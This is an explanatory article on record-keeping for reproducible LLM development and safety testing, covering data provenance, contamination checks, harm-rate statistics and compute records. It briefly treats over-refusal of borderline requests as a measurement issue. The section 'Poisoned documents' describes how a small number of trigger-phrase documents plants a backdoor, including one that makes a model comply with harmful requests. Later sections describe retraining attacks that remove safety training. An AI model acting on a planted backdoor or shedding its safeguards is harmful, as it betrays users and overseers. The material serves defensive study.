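# Record-keeping for reproducible development and safety testing of large language models

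## What has to be recorded, and for whom

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which the developer obtains through training, a long automatic process that adjusts them using examples. Record-keeping for such a model means saving enough about its training and subsequent safety tests for another person to rebuild the model, rerun the tests, or check the developer's claims about either. Ordinary software needs less of this because a reviewer can read the source code. Nobody can audit a trillion weights by reading them, as Hatta (2026) points out in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, so a reviewer can only examine the procedure that produced them.

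### How developers make and test a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, divides development into stages. Developers first collect text, much of it from the web, remove duplicates and harmful material, and put the rest into a standard format. In pretraining, they train the model on up to trillions of examples, adjusting its weights until it predicts them well. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips (GPUs) and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on a smaller, selected set of examples. In reinforcement learning, they reward outputs that people prefer or that pass an automatic check. Developers usually alternate between post-training and evaluation, in which they send the model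 test requests and score its replies. Finally, they build the model into a system with an interface, filters and other software.

Current projects split these stages more finely. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists six: pretraining, mid-training, an extension to longer texts, supervised fine-tuning, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning. Each stage starts from the previous stage's weights and adds its own data and settings, so a gap in the records at one stage prevents an exact rebuild of everything after it.

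Four terms recur in such records. A *seed* is the number that starts a pseudo-random generator, which supplies the chance elements of training, such as the order of the documents. The same seed gives the same sequence of random numbers. A *checkpoint* is a saved state of training. A full checkpoint holds the weights, the running statistics of the optimizer (the routine that adjusts the weights), the state of the random-number generator and the position in the data, so that training can resume where it stopped. A *hash* is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. A *manifest* is a file that lists every item in a dataset or software environment with its version and hash.

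Oba, Mizuki and colleagues (2026) give a good example of such records in use in *SwaFlow*. They trained a family of research models on trillions of tokens (word fragments) from a public corpus, which they pinned to one revision. A seed generates the document order, so they did not need to store the order itself. They released 386 full checkpoints, with optimizer state and data position, and an index for tracing any checkpoint back to the documents used to train it. Their code also checks that the regenerated order matches what training actually read, because the seed alone records only the intended order.

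### The inputs that determine a model

Hatta lists seven things that jointly determine how a trained model behaves:

- the training code, including the parts that load data, cut text into tokens and compute the error;
- the training data, often billions of documents;
- the hyperparameters, which are settings the developer chooses, such as the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) and the seeds;
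- the random numbers that the run actually drew;
- the software toolchain, from the deep-learning framework down to the compiler;
- the hardware, including the GPU design, its driver and the network between chips;
- the resulting weights.

The weights are an output of the other six items. They belong on the list because they are the part that runs, and because anyone rebuilding the model needs the originals to check whether the rebuild succeeded.

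An exact rebuild requires every item on the list. The corpus must be the original one, since even a substantially equivalent dataset leads to different weights. Recording the seeds is not enough for a run spread over many machines, because the random draws also depend on how the software schedules the work. Chips and library versions differ in how they round the same sum, so the same code and data can produce different results on a different toolchain or hardware. Someone who has only the weights can use the model but cannot confirm that the disclosed procedure produced it.

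Hatta's minimum record starts with the exact corpus and the code that preprocessed it, pinned to fixed versions. It also includes every hyperparameter, the model's starting weights (or the seed that produced them), the optimizer state saved with each checkpoint, and details of the toolchain and hardware that a third party can verify by hash. Disclosing all of these does not guarantee an identical result, because the training process must also run deterministically.

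### Rebuilding, replicating, auditing

How much of that list a checker needs depends on what the checker wants to do. It is safer to name that goal than to rely on the terms "reproducibility" and "replicability", because their definitions conflict. *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020) collects several, including Drummond's: "Reproducibility requires changes; replicability avoids them." The US National Academies use the words nearly the other way round, with reproducibility for the same data and code and replicability for new data. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, swapped its own two definitions to match common scientific usage, according to *Repeatability, Reproducibility, Replicability, Reusability (4R) in Journals' Policies and Software/Data Management* (2023).

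**Bitwise reproduction** is a rerun that gives exactly the same bits. Colliot, Thibeau-Sutre and Burgos (2022), in *Reproducibility in machine learning for medical imaging*, list its requirements as the data, code, split between training and test data, rule for choosing the final model, seeds, software and operating-system versions, GPU model, and threading (how the program divides work among parallel processes). Critics have called it a waste of effort, useful only for catching fraud, which is rare. Colliot and colleagues reply that honest errors are much more common than fraud and that exact reruns also expose these, such as test data that leaked into training. They would still not require exact reruns of every study. Cost mostly rules out such a requirement for the largest models. Hatta, an advocate of exact rebuilds, concedes that at 2026 prices it is not meaningful to demand a full rebuild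 of a trillion-parameter model from most actors, and would accept third parties rebuilding only parts of a run.

**Statistical reproduction** requires only that a rerun's results fall within the expected spread of repeated runs. Exact seeds matter less here, but the record has to include the spread. Hatta proposes that developers state a "reproducibility budget", meaning the numerical tolerance they allow and the statistical test used to certify it. Unless someone fixes both before the rerun, almost any result can be called close enough.

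**Replication with new data or code** tests whether a finding holds outside its original setup, and a clear description is more useful for this than the original files. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) ranks studies by what their authors share, from a description alone, through code and data, to the whole experiment. The more a study shares, the easier it is to reproduce, but the less a successful reproduction shows about whether the result generalises. When a replication fails, researchers usually can't tell without fuller records whether the finding was false or the new setup differed in some way that mattered.

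**An audit** checks a claim without rebuilding the model. For example, if a developer says its training data contained none of the test questions, an auditor can use the manifest to confirm which files the training run used, then search them for the questions. Hatta uses "audit" to mean confirming that the claimed inputs yield the claimed outputs, which requires rerunning at least part of the work. Checking the files takes far less work, but it depends on the records being true.

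### Who reads the records

A developer's own staff need the most detail, because they have to resume a run after a crash or work out months later why a model behaves oddly. *Reversible Foundations* (2026), an account of training a 120-billion-parameter model, separates three layers of evidence: the published weights and related files, the published code, and the internal logs, checkpoints and session records. The internal layer gives more detail than the code can about how the released checkpoints were produced.

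An auditor or regulator needs fewer records but has to see originals, some of which the developer will not publish. Medicine has long handled this with the semi-public datasets that Colliot and colleagues describe, which researchers may use for an approved project but may not pass on. AI developers give some outside testers comparable access to model versions that ordinary customers cannot use. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the report of test results released with those models, outside evaluators receive several versions of the model, which can include one that never went through harmlessness training.

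The public sees the least of these records, and how much it sees varies widely between developers. Anthropic describes its training data in one paragraph, as a proprietary mix of public web information, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) offers every training dataset for download, with versions and licences. Developers have some sound reasons for withholding information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that trade secrets sometimes justify limits, the law often bars developers from redistributing personal or copyrighted text, and a published test can end up in the next model's training data.

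Developers are still responsible for keeping the record. Longpre, Biderman and colleagues (2024), in *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet*, found that data documentation was often an afterthought, and advised developers to start it early and add to it throughout collection and processing.

### An example: "the model refuses 98% of harmful requests"

Checking a developer's claim about a model's harm rate takes no new training run, but it requires every kind of record. Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a harm rate depends not only on the model but also on how the testers try to elicit harm, how they score replies, which threats they have in mind and how they sample.

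*Data.* The checker needs to know whether the test requests, or close copies, were in the training data. If they were, the model may have learned to refuse those particular requests, and 98% may overstate how often it would refuse unfamiliar ones.

*Algorithm.* The checker needs the hash of the tested checkpoint and a record of its post-training. Developers save many checkpoints during training, and a score from an earlier one may not hold for the released one. Developers should also record what the training rewarded. The *judge* is the model, classifier or person that decides whether a reply counts as harmful. If the same judge supplied the reward in training and scored the test, part of the 98% reflects how well the model fitted that judge's quirks.

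*Infrastructure.* How the developer ran the model can matter more than which model it was. Anthropic measured how often Fable 5.1's replies to harmful requests did not facilitate the harm. The figure was 94.67% without a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and 99.53% on the claude.ai website with its system prompt, which is an elevenfold drop in the failure rate. Claude Opus 5 scored 96.34% without a system prompt and 98.54% on claude.ai, so which model does better depends on the setup. Neither measurement included the further safeguards that Anthropic applies in production.

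Test records should also include the sampling settings. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models under 20 combinations of seed and temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters each choice of word. Depending on the model, the verdict changed at least once for between 18% and 28% of prompts. For Llama 3.1 8B, one of the four, the verdict from a single try matched the verdict from repeated tries 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. A developer who tests at temperature 0 and deploys at 1 is therefore testing the model under conditions where it behaves more consistently than it will in use.

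*Test.* The checker needs the requests themselves, because some requests labelled harmful are not. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a published set of 160 requests. Of the ten about political activities, they judged that only one would clearly breach OpenAI's policy if a model complied, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A model that refuses all ten gets a perfect score even though some of those refusals are excessively cautious. The record should therefore include the refusal rate on harmless requests alongside the 98%, as Anthropic's does (0% without a system prompt, 0.34% on claude.ai). It should also include the version of the test. Anthropic notes that older models' scores differ from those in earlier system cards because it routinely updates the evaluation, so a rise from 97% to 98% between two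 releases could come from changes to the test alone.

The number of attempts per request also has to be recorded. Suppose one model always refuses 98 requests in 100 and always answers the other two, while another has a 2% chance of answering any request. Both score 98% on a single try. After 50 independent tries per request, the first model has answered 2% of the requests at least once, and the second has answered 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that used the best of 392 responses for one attack and a single response for the other. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

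The judge's error rates can account for the whole remaining 2%. Let α be the true share of harmful replies, TPR the share of harmful replies that the judge catches, and FPR the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. For one try per request, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate as

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

If 4% of a model's replies are harmful, a judge that catches half of them and never raises a false alarm will report a rate of 2%. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies will report the same rate for a model that never produces harmful ones. Larsen's two judges disagreed on 10.9% of replies, which is several times larger than a rate of this size. The scoring rule also has to cover partial replies. In Larsen's tests, Llama 3.1 8B refused 83.1% of the time, complied 5.9% of the time and gave partial help in the rest, so its refusal rate is 83% or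 94% depending on whether partial help counts as refusal.

The number of requests determines how much the results can prove. If a model refuses 49 of 50 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its refusal rate runs from about 89% to 99.9%. If it refuses 9,800 of 10,000, the interval extends only about 0.3 percentage points either side of 98%. Kaur calculates that a test needs 299 requests before a model that fails 1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of passing with no failures.

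Few of these faults can be fixed later if only a summary score was kept. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published definitions of success rates were often ambiguous and that the released code often left out the computation. They had to run new experiments because the existing logs were not detailed enough. A sufficient log for the 98% claim contains every request, reply and verdict, with the settings that produced each one.

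## Training data: sources, processing and order

Before a model trains on a web page, half a dozen programs fetch the page, extract its text, filter it, remove duplicates, mix the result with other sources and shuffle everything. A developer who keeps only the final dataset cannot later tell what any of these programs did.

*Provenance* is the record of where data came from and how the developer obtained them. *Lineage* is the record of what happened to the data afterwards, including which datasets went into which others. Usage varies, and *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 95 publications, quotes a definition of provenance that covers both origins and processing. The distinction is useful because developers can often reconstruct lineage from saved code and inputs, but they usually can't recover provenance that nobody wrote down when the data were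 collected.

### From web page to training step

The record of a document starts when a crawler, a program that downloads pages automatically, fetches it. The same address can serve different text a week later, so the address alone does not identify what was fetched. Hohensinner and colleagues point out that sources change through editing and that earlier versions can become inaccessible. The developer therefore needs to record the address, the time of the fetch and a hash of the bytes received. For a Wikipedia article, the time shows which revision the model was trained on, and so whether it included a vandal's edit.

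Publishers change their licences over time, and site owners change robots.txt, the file that lists what crawlers may not fetch. A developer who wants to show in 2028 that a fetch in 2026 complied with both needs copies of them saved on the day of the fetch. For text that people sold or donated, the equivalent record is the contract or consent form, which states the permitted uses.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) give an unusually full public account of how they filtered training data. They trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on text from which they had removed biology related to weapons. Their filter first flags suspicious documents using a keyword list, which another language model extracted from 24,453 biology documents. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, can then score each flagged document, and the pipeline drops those that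 score above a set threshold. The keyword stage cleared 91.58% of the pretraining documents, so the slower classifier did not have to process them.

O'Brien and colleagues also report how much each version of the filter removed. The "strong" filter drops every document the keyword list catches, which came to 8.42% of documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter closing phase. The "weak" filter differs only in the closing phase, where the classifier cleared about half of the suspicious documents, so only 4.96% of all documents were removed. To keep the share of science similar, they filled the gap with other documents that the classifier had cleared, a substitution that readers could not infer from the removal percentages alone.

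Even here, one sentence of the paper sets the keyword rule at "two or more" terms and the next sets it at more than two, so a reader can't tell what happened to a document with exactly two. The only way to find out is to check the released filtering code. A filter record should therefore consist of the code, the keyword list, the classifier's hash and the numerical threshold, with the prose description as a guide to them.

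Developers should record deduplication in similar detail. Exact duplicates are easy to find because they have the same hash. For near-duplicates, developers commonly use MinHash, which estimates from small fingerprints how many short word sequences two texts share. The result depends on the similarity threshold and on whether the program compares whole documents or paragraphs. Developers should also record which copy they kept, because copies of the same text may have different dates and licences.

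For synthetic data, meaning text that a model wrote, developers should record the generating model's exact version, the prompt, the sampling settings and any document that the prompt contained. They should also keep the outputs, since nobody can run the prompt again if a company retires the model. Hohensinner and colleagues warn that training on another model's output adds a second layer of unknown sources, namely whatever that model learned from. Records of synthetic data also help others investigate a failed experiment. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite biology papers with false facts, hoping that a model trained on the results would learn errors in place of dangerous knowledge. Instead, the texts often raised the scores of models trained on filtered data when those models were tested on hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that the texts still taught the models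 enough biology to guess well, and they published the prompts, so others can test that explanation.

The *mixture weights* set the share of training tokens that comes from each source. These shares are not proportional to the sources' sizes, because developers repeat small, valuable collections and use only part of large ones. O'Brien and colleagues trained every model on 550 billion tokens. Filtering left less text for some models, so their training passed over it slightly more than once. The record therefore has to include each source's share and the number of passes over it.

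The *tokenizer* cuts text into tokens and gives each a number. If its vocabulary changes, the same sentence turns into a different sequence of numbers, so the tokenizer needs its own version and hash. Token counts from different tokenizers are not comparable, which matters when a developer reports a dataset's size only in tokens.

Finally, the training software joins short documents and cuts long ones to fill sequences of fixed length, then groups the sequences into batches. It updates the model's weights once per batch, starting from the weights the previous batch produced, so the same documents in a different order produce a different model. A restart after a crash can skip or repeat data without anyone noticing, unless the developer logs each batch or checks the regenerated order, as SwaFlow's developers do.

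### A worked manifest entry

The following invented entry traces one document, a forum thread about plant disease, through all of these stages.

```
document:      web-2026-03/part-00417/88213
source:        gardening forum, thread 5521 (full address stored)
fetched:       2026-03-14 08:21 UTC
raw hash:      9c1e...07b4
licence:       CC BY-SA 4.0, as displayed on the page
crawler rule:  fetching allowed (copy of robots.txt stored)
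extraction:    text-extractor 2.3
filter 1:      biology keywords v4, 3 terms found, sent to filter 2
filter 2:      classifier v2, score 0.12, threshold 0.50, kept
duplicates:    MinHash, threshold 0.80, kept 1 of 6 copies
synthetic:     no
clean hash:    41fa...c95d
tokenizer:     v3, 1,312 tokens
mixture:       "forums", 2 passes
read at:       steps 210,344 and 688,019
```

Anyone with another copy of the crawl can use the raw hash to confirm that both copies contain the same page. The clean hash is a check on the processing, since running the listed extractor on the raw page with the same settings should produce text with this hash. The classifier's score is worth keeping even though the document passed. If the developer later decides that the threshold should have been 0.10, they can search the scores for every document that the new threshold would have excluded. The last line shows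 that checkpoints from before step 210,344 had not yet been trained on this thread.

Documents that a filter removed also need entries, with the reason for removal. Without these entries, nobody can check whether the filter removed harmless text.

Keeping such detailed records for every document takes up storage. FineWeb, a public web corpus that Hohensinner and colleagues describe, contains up to 15 trillion tokens in 44 terabytes. If its documents averaged 1,000 tokens, there would be 15 billion of them, and entries of 600 bytes each would fill 9 terabytes, about a fifth as much as the text itself. Developers can shrink the records by storing shared settings once per file and by regenerating the batch order from a seed.

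### Datasheets and Croissant

Early dataset documentation was written in prose. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru et al., 2021) proposed a document for each dataset that covers its motivation, composition, collection, processing, uses, distribution and maintenance. Datasheets are informative to read, but programs can't reliably check them. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz et al., 2026) adds that such documents take a lot of work to write and are hard to standardise.

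*Croissant* (2024) introduced a machine-readable format, which describes a dataset in a fixed vocabulary so that software can find and load it. *Croissant Baker* (2026), which presents a tool for writing such descriptions, lists four parts:

- general information, such as the name, licence and creators;
- the files, with their locations and formats;
- the structure of the records inside the files;
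- machine-learning details, such as which records are for training and which for testing.

MLCommons, the consortium that maintains the Croissant format, published version 1.1 in January 2026 and lists provenance among the main additions (MLCommons, 2026). A Croissant file can now record what a dataset derives from, which process generated it and which person or program was responsible. It can record this for a whole dataset, one file or a single value, for example by identifying the annotator who assigned a label. The new version also has codes for usage conditions, so software can check whether a particular use, such as commercial use, is allowed.

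MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) requires a name, description, licence, creator, address, publication date and list of files. It recommends a version number and strongly recommends hashes for datasets that have versions. A description can therefore conform to the standard without including either, though these are the two items that matter most for a rebuild. The specification advises against hashing files that are still changing, so a developer who trains on a growing dataset should save a dated copy.

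Machine-readable descriptions can also contain errors that people overlook. In one of the specification's examples, the text describes a policy that allows general research use, but the code below it permits health, medical or biomedical use, which is what software enforcing the policy would allow.

Adoption has been fast. MLCommons counts 700,000 datasets with Croissant metadata, and the large hosting sites Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML support the format. These numbers are weak evidence of thorough documentation, because hosting sites generate the metadata automatically from the files, so it includes file names and column types but not how people collected the data. According to Arda and colleagues, the research conference NeurIPS now requires every dataset submission to include Croissant's "responsible AI" fields, which cover matters such as collection, annotation and limitations.

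Arda and colleagues also measured how much of this information dataset papers contain. They looked for 30 Croissant fields in each of 602 papers, mostly about widely downloaded datasets. The average paper documented 19.2 of them. More than 99% gave a name, description and creator, and more than 90% discussed uses and limitations, but fewer than a quarter stated when the data were collected, which is hard to recover later. The results came from a language model, and people checked them for only 102 of the papers. The count also covers only the papers themselves, so a collection date given on a dataset's web page would not be included.

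Croissant describes datasets rather than training runs, so a developer needs separate records for the mixture weights, the number of passes and the batch order.

### What audits of licences and lineage found

Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, checked how well the information on hosting sites matches what dataset creators intended. They examined 1,858 text datasets from 44 popular fine-tuning collections. For each dataset, annotators gathered every licence statement they could find on GitHub, on Hugging Face, in papers and elsewhere, then looked for a licence that the creators had attached to the data and not only to the accompanying code. They classified the licence by whether it allows commercial use, requires attribution, and requires derived datasets to carry the same terms. Where a dataset had several licences, they applied the strictest.

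The hosting sites gave no licence for 72% of the datasets. The annotators' search reduced that share to 30%, so more than half of the missing licences existed but were not shown on the hosting sites. Of the Hugging Face licences the auditors analysed, 66% were in a different category of use from the one the auditors assigned, often a more permissive one. The abstract gives this error rate only as above 50%. The audit later appeared in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI* (2024).

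The figures cover only fine-tuning data in 2023, and the auditors relied on creators' own licence statements. They also caution that a compiler who scraped other people's text may have no copyright in it to license. The legal position is therefore less certain than the percentages suggest. If a rights holder forces a dataset offline because someone mislabelled its licence, outsiders can no longer rebuild the models trained on it.

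Information gets lost largely because developers build datasets out of other datasets. Two projects from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory have mapped these connections for post-training data. *OpenDataArena* (2025) describes the method, which uses language models to read documentation:

1. A program confirms that a dataset exists on Hugging Face and dates from 2020 or later.
2. Language models collect its description, linked code pages, blog posts and papers.
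3. Other models pick out the datasets that its creators actually built on, ignoring those they mention only for comparison. For each link they record the source, the type of relationship, a confidence level and the passage that supports it.
4. A further model merges duplicate names and discards unsupported links. People review the links with low confidence, and the process starts again with each source it found.

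In *OpenDataArena*, this procedure started from 70 popular datasets and reached 411 datasets and 941 links. *Tracing the Roots* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2026) started from 83 and reached 430 datasets and 971 links. In both graphs, mathematics datasets have the longest ancestries, with a few old collections rewritten repeatedly. The average depth of mathematics datasets is 5.18 generations in *OpenDataArena* and 2.92 in *Tracing the Roots*. The projects started from different datasets and may have averaged over different sets, so these figures are better for comparing fields within one graph than for measuring the datasets' true depth.

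Li and colleagues used their graph to look for datasets that had included the same source twice. They counted examples whose instruction, input and output all matched exactly. Of the 83 datasets, 17 had more than 1% redundancy, and one, open-instruct-v1, had 46.48%. Its creators had included an older collection as well as other datasets that already contained it. Training on such a dataset unintentionally gives some examples extra weight. Exact matching misses reworded copies, so the true redundancy may be higher.

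Because the method relies on documentation, even a better language model could not find a source that the creators left out or concealed. A developer's own lineage records would supply the information that otherwise has to be guessed in these reconstructions.

### Overlap between training and test data

Researchers call the presence of test questions in the training data *contamination*. They have several ways to look for it, and each misses something.

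The simplest way to check training data for test questions is n-gram matching. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. The checker splits each test question into overlapping n-grams, searches the training data for them, and flags the question if enough of them turn up. With n = 13, a 40-word question gives 28 n-grams. Changing every tenth word would break all of them, because no unchanged run would be longer than nine words. The method therefore finds copies well but often misses paraphrases. A smaller n catches more reworded questions but also flags common phrases.

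Embedding search handles paraphrases better. A model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The checker then looks for training documents whose embeddings are close to that of a test question. It is hard to set the threshold for a match, because two different exercises about the same theorem will also have similar embeddings. Both methods require scanning the training data, which takes a lot of computation for a large corpus and is impossible for an outsider who does not have the data.

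Checking lineage first takes less work. If a dataset's ancestors include a benchmark (a standard test set), the checker knows where to look for leakage. Li and colleagues found 19 datasets with some leakage from five benchmarks. Two of them, DeepScaleR-Preview-Dataset and Big-Math-RL-Verified, included Omni-MATH, a test of olympiad mathematics, and had leakage rates of 79.48% and 57.97%. The creators of a third dataset, Caco-1.3M, did not add Omni-MATH directly, but the dataset inherited 37.95% of the test because they built it on the other two.

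*OpenDataArena* had already reported the link between Big-Math-RL-Verified and Omni-MATH, and another between the DeepCoder-Preview-Dataset and the programming test LiveCodeBench. It also uses both tests to rank training datasets by how much they improve a model, so a dataset may rank higher because it contains the test questions.

A lineage link shows only that leakage is possible. A dataset's creators may have removed the test questions, and the differing rates for datasets that all descend from Omni-MATH show how much can change when one dataset is derived from another. It is sensible to use lineage to choose which datasets to check and text matching to confirm leakage. Crawl dates also help, because text fetched before a test existed cannot contain the finished test, although it may contain the older exam or competition problems that the test's makers collected.

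To estimate how much overlap between the training data and a test affected a model's score, evaluators have to compare its scores on leaked and clean questions, because the amount of overlap is not enough to estimate the effect. This comparison requires a list of the leaked questions. The record of a contamination check should therefore include the test's version, the matching method and its settings, the matches themselves, and whether the developer removed the matching documents from the training data or the questions from the test.

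A model can also score well on a multiple-choice test without contamination if the answer options give away the correct answer. O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a benchmark of four-option questions, and found that always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. They dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. Without a check like this, an auditor might mistakenly attribute a high score to contamination and search the training data for leaked questions.

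### Poisoned documents

Some safety claims are about what the training data contains, and testing the finished model cannot settle them. The hardest case is a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that ordinary tests will probably miss because it appears only when the input contains a particular trigger phrase. An attacker can plant one by publishing documents that a crawler will collect.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many poisoned documents an attack needs. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Larger models received proportionally more text, as is usual. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained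 ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. A successful attack makes the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appears.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to attack. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

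A data record therefore needs more than a summary by source or topic, which would not reveal 250 poisoned documents. Spot-checking is also unlikely to find them. If documents averaged 1,000 tokens, the largest model's 260 billion training tokens would come from 260 million documents, about one in a million of them poisoned. An auditor who read 10,000 at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing even one poisoned document, and would have to read about three million for a 95% chance.

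With a complete manifest, a developer who suspects a trigger phrase, a website or a week of crawling can search for every matching document and find the step at which the model was first trained on one. Any full checkpoint from before that step is a clean place to restart. Souly and colleagues note that defenders have an advantage because they can inspect the data and the model after the attacker has chosen the documents. This advantage depends on the developer having kept the data.

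Batch order also matters. Souly and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of models released with code, intermediate checkpoints and optimizer states. With these records, the team could resume training from the halfway point and vary how they mixed in the poisoned examples, without repeating full training runs. When they packed more poisoned examples into each batch, the model needed to see more of them in total before the attack worked. They suspect that the number of successive weight updates matters, since dense batches provide fewer updates for the same number of examples. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the poison. They compared only three mixtures and drew no general rule. An investigator who wants to know whether a backdoor has faded would still need to start from the batch record.

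The study does not establish how dangerous pretraining attacks are in practice. Its largest models are small by current standards, and its attack made models produce gibberish or switch languages, which is easier to teach than sabotage. It also did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives realistic safety training. A full manifest is worth keeping whether or not the worst case is realistic, because a developer without one could not investigate even a crude attack.

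### Illegal images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a collection of more than five billion captioned images for training image models. The non-profit organisation LAION distributed it as a list of web addresses with captions, so users had to download the images themselves. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some links led to child sexual abuse material. LAION withdrew the dataset and released a cleaned version the following year. O'Brien and colleagues cite Thiel's report as part of the evidence that modern models' training datasets contain abusive material.

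Investigators look for such images mainly by comparing fingerprints with databases of known illegal material, so that nobody has to view the pictures. Unlike ordinary hashes, these fingerprints still match after an image is resized or recompressed. A developer who stores them at download can check a collection again whenever the databases grow. With only the addresses, the developer has to download the images again and will miss any that have since moved or disappeared, even though a model may have trained on them.

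Correcting the public list did not change the copies that people had already downloaded or the models they had trained. To find out whether a model was affected, its developer needs to know which version of the list the team used, which downloads succeeded and which images passed the filters. Records cannot always allow an exact rebuild, because nobody may keep illegal images for that purpose. The developer has to delete the files but can keep their fingerprints, the date of deletion and the reason.

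### Filtering as a safeguard

The safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* is the filtering of training data, so the data record is the evidence for it. Most safety training teaches a model to withhold what it knows, and someone who can download the weights can undo that with a little more training. O'Brien and colleagues instead used the filter described above to try to keep the model from learning the knowledge at all. They then attacked their own models by training them for 10,000 steps on up to 300 million tokens of the excluded biology. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models trained to withhold the knowledge with the best existing methods, and they showed no loss of general ability. The classifier stage used less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

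Filtering hazardous information out of the training data doesn't stop a model from using it when someone supplies it, for instance through a search tool. An added defence helped with that, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both retraining and supplied documents. O'Brien and colleagues also doubt that filtering works for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harm, which don't depend on specific facts. They took their keyword list from the same collection of papers that they used for the retraining attack, so the results are weaker evidence about hazardous biology outside that collection.

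Outsiders can test what a model knows by asking it questions, but a low score may mean that the model never saw the material or that it was trained not to reveal it. The second safeguard is much easier to remove. The filter record, together with proof that the training run used the filtered files, lets outsiders distinguish the two cases without a resource-intensive attack on the model. When O'Brien and colleagues wrote, several leading developers had said publicly that they filter pretraining data for harmful content, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how, how much, or how they judged the result.

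O'Brien and colleagues released their models, filtering code and training data, but withheld the documents that the filter had removed. Collected in one place, those documents would help the people the filter is meant to stop. An auditor checking which documents were removed by mistake would need restricted access to them.

### Data that developers cannot keep or share

When a dataset is published as a list of web addresses instead of text, as with the LAION list, its contents change as pages vanish, move behind paywalls or are edited. Two people who download the same list a year apart get different datasets. An address can also pass to a new owner, who then controls what later users receive. Hashes reveal these changes but can't restore the old text, so a developer who wants to be able to rebuild a model has to keep a copy.

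A developer who can legally keep a text but not republish it can still publish the processing code, the mixture weights and a description of each source, and can show the text itself to an auditor under restriction. *Croissant Baker* addresses datasets, many of them medical, that their custodians are not allowed to upload anywhere. The tool writes the Croissant description from the files, so the custodian can share the description without the data. A person still has to fill in the responsible-AI fields.

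Publishing hashes in place of text can still expose private information. Although a long document can't be computed from its hash, anyone can hash a guess and compare the results. If an entry consists of a phone number or a name and birth date, trying every possibility is quick. Developers can hash larger files rather than individual entries, or use cryptographic commitments, which add a secret random value to each entry.

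Deletion is harder to reconcile with reproducibility. European privacy law gives people a right to have their data erased, and Hohensinner and colleagues report that no general method exists for removing one person's data from a trained model. Suppose a developer deletes 50 documents from the stored corpus on request. The model has still learned from them, but the developer can no longer rebuild it exactly and can at best reproduce it statistically by rerunning training without them. If the manifest keeps an entry for each deletion, with its position in the training order and no personal content, an auditor can at least see the 50 places where the stored corpus differs from the data used to train the model.

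## Compute infrastructure: hardware, software and failures

Repeating a training run takes more than keeping every document, because the run also depended on thousands of chips, the software that drove them, and what the engineers did when something broke. The infrastructure record covers all of this. It also gives the total computation that went into a model, which laws and many safety arguments rely on.

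### What the record contains

A large model does not fit on one chip, so developers combine several ways of dividing the work. With *data parallelism*, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes different documents, and the groups then combine their results. With *tensor parallelism*, several chips share the arithmetic inside each layer. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers usually keep tensor parallelism within one *node*, a server with its own group of chips, because data moves fastest there. The division of work affects the order in which chips add partial results, which can change the last digits of a sum.

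| Item | What to record | What it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | type, number, and which nodes ran which steps | estimating operations, tracing a faulty chip |
| Network | interconnect (the links between chips) and cluster layout | explaining slow or failed communication |
| Division of work | copies of the model, chips per copy, documents per chip | resuming from a checkpoint, repeating the same sums |
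| Number formats | precision of weights, sums and optimizer state | estimating operations, explaining rounding differences |
| Software | driver, compiler and library versions, hash of the container image | rebuilding the environment |
| Time and energy | start and end of each job, chip-hours, electricity | checking the operation count, reporting energy use |
| Total operations | the figure, how the developer counted, what it includes | legal thresholds, comparing models |

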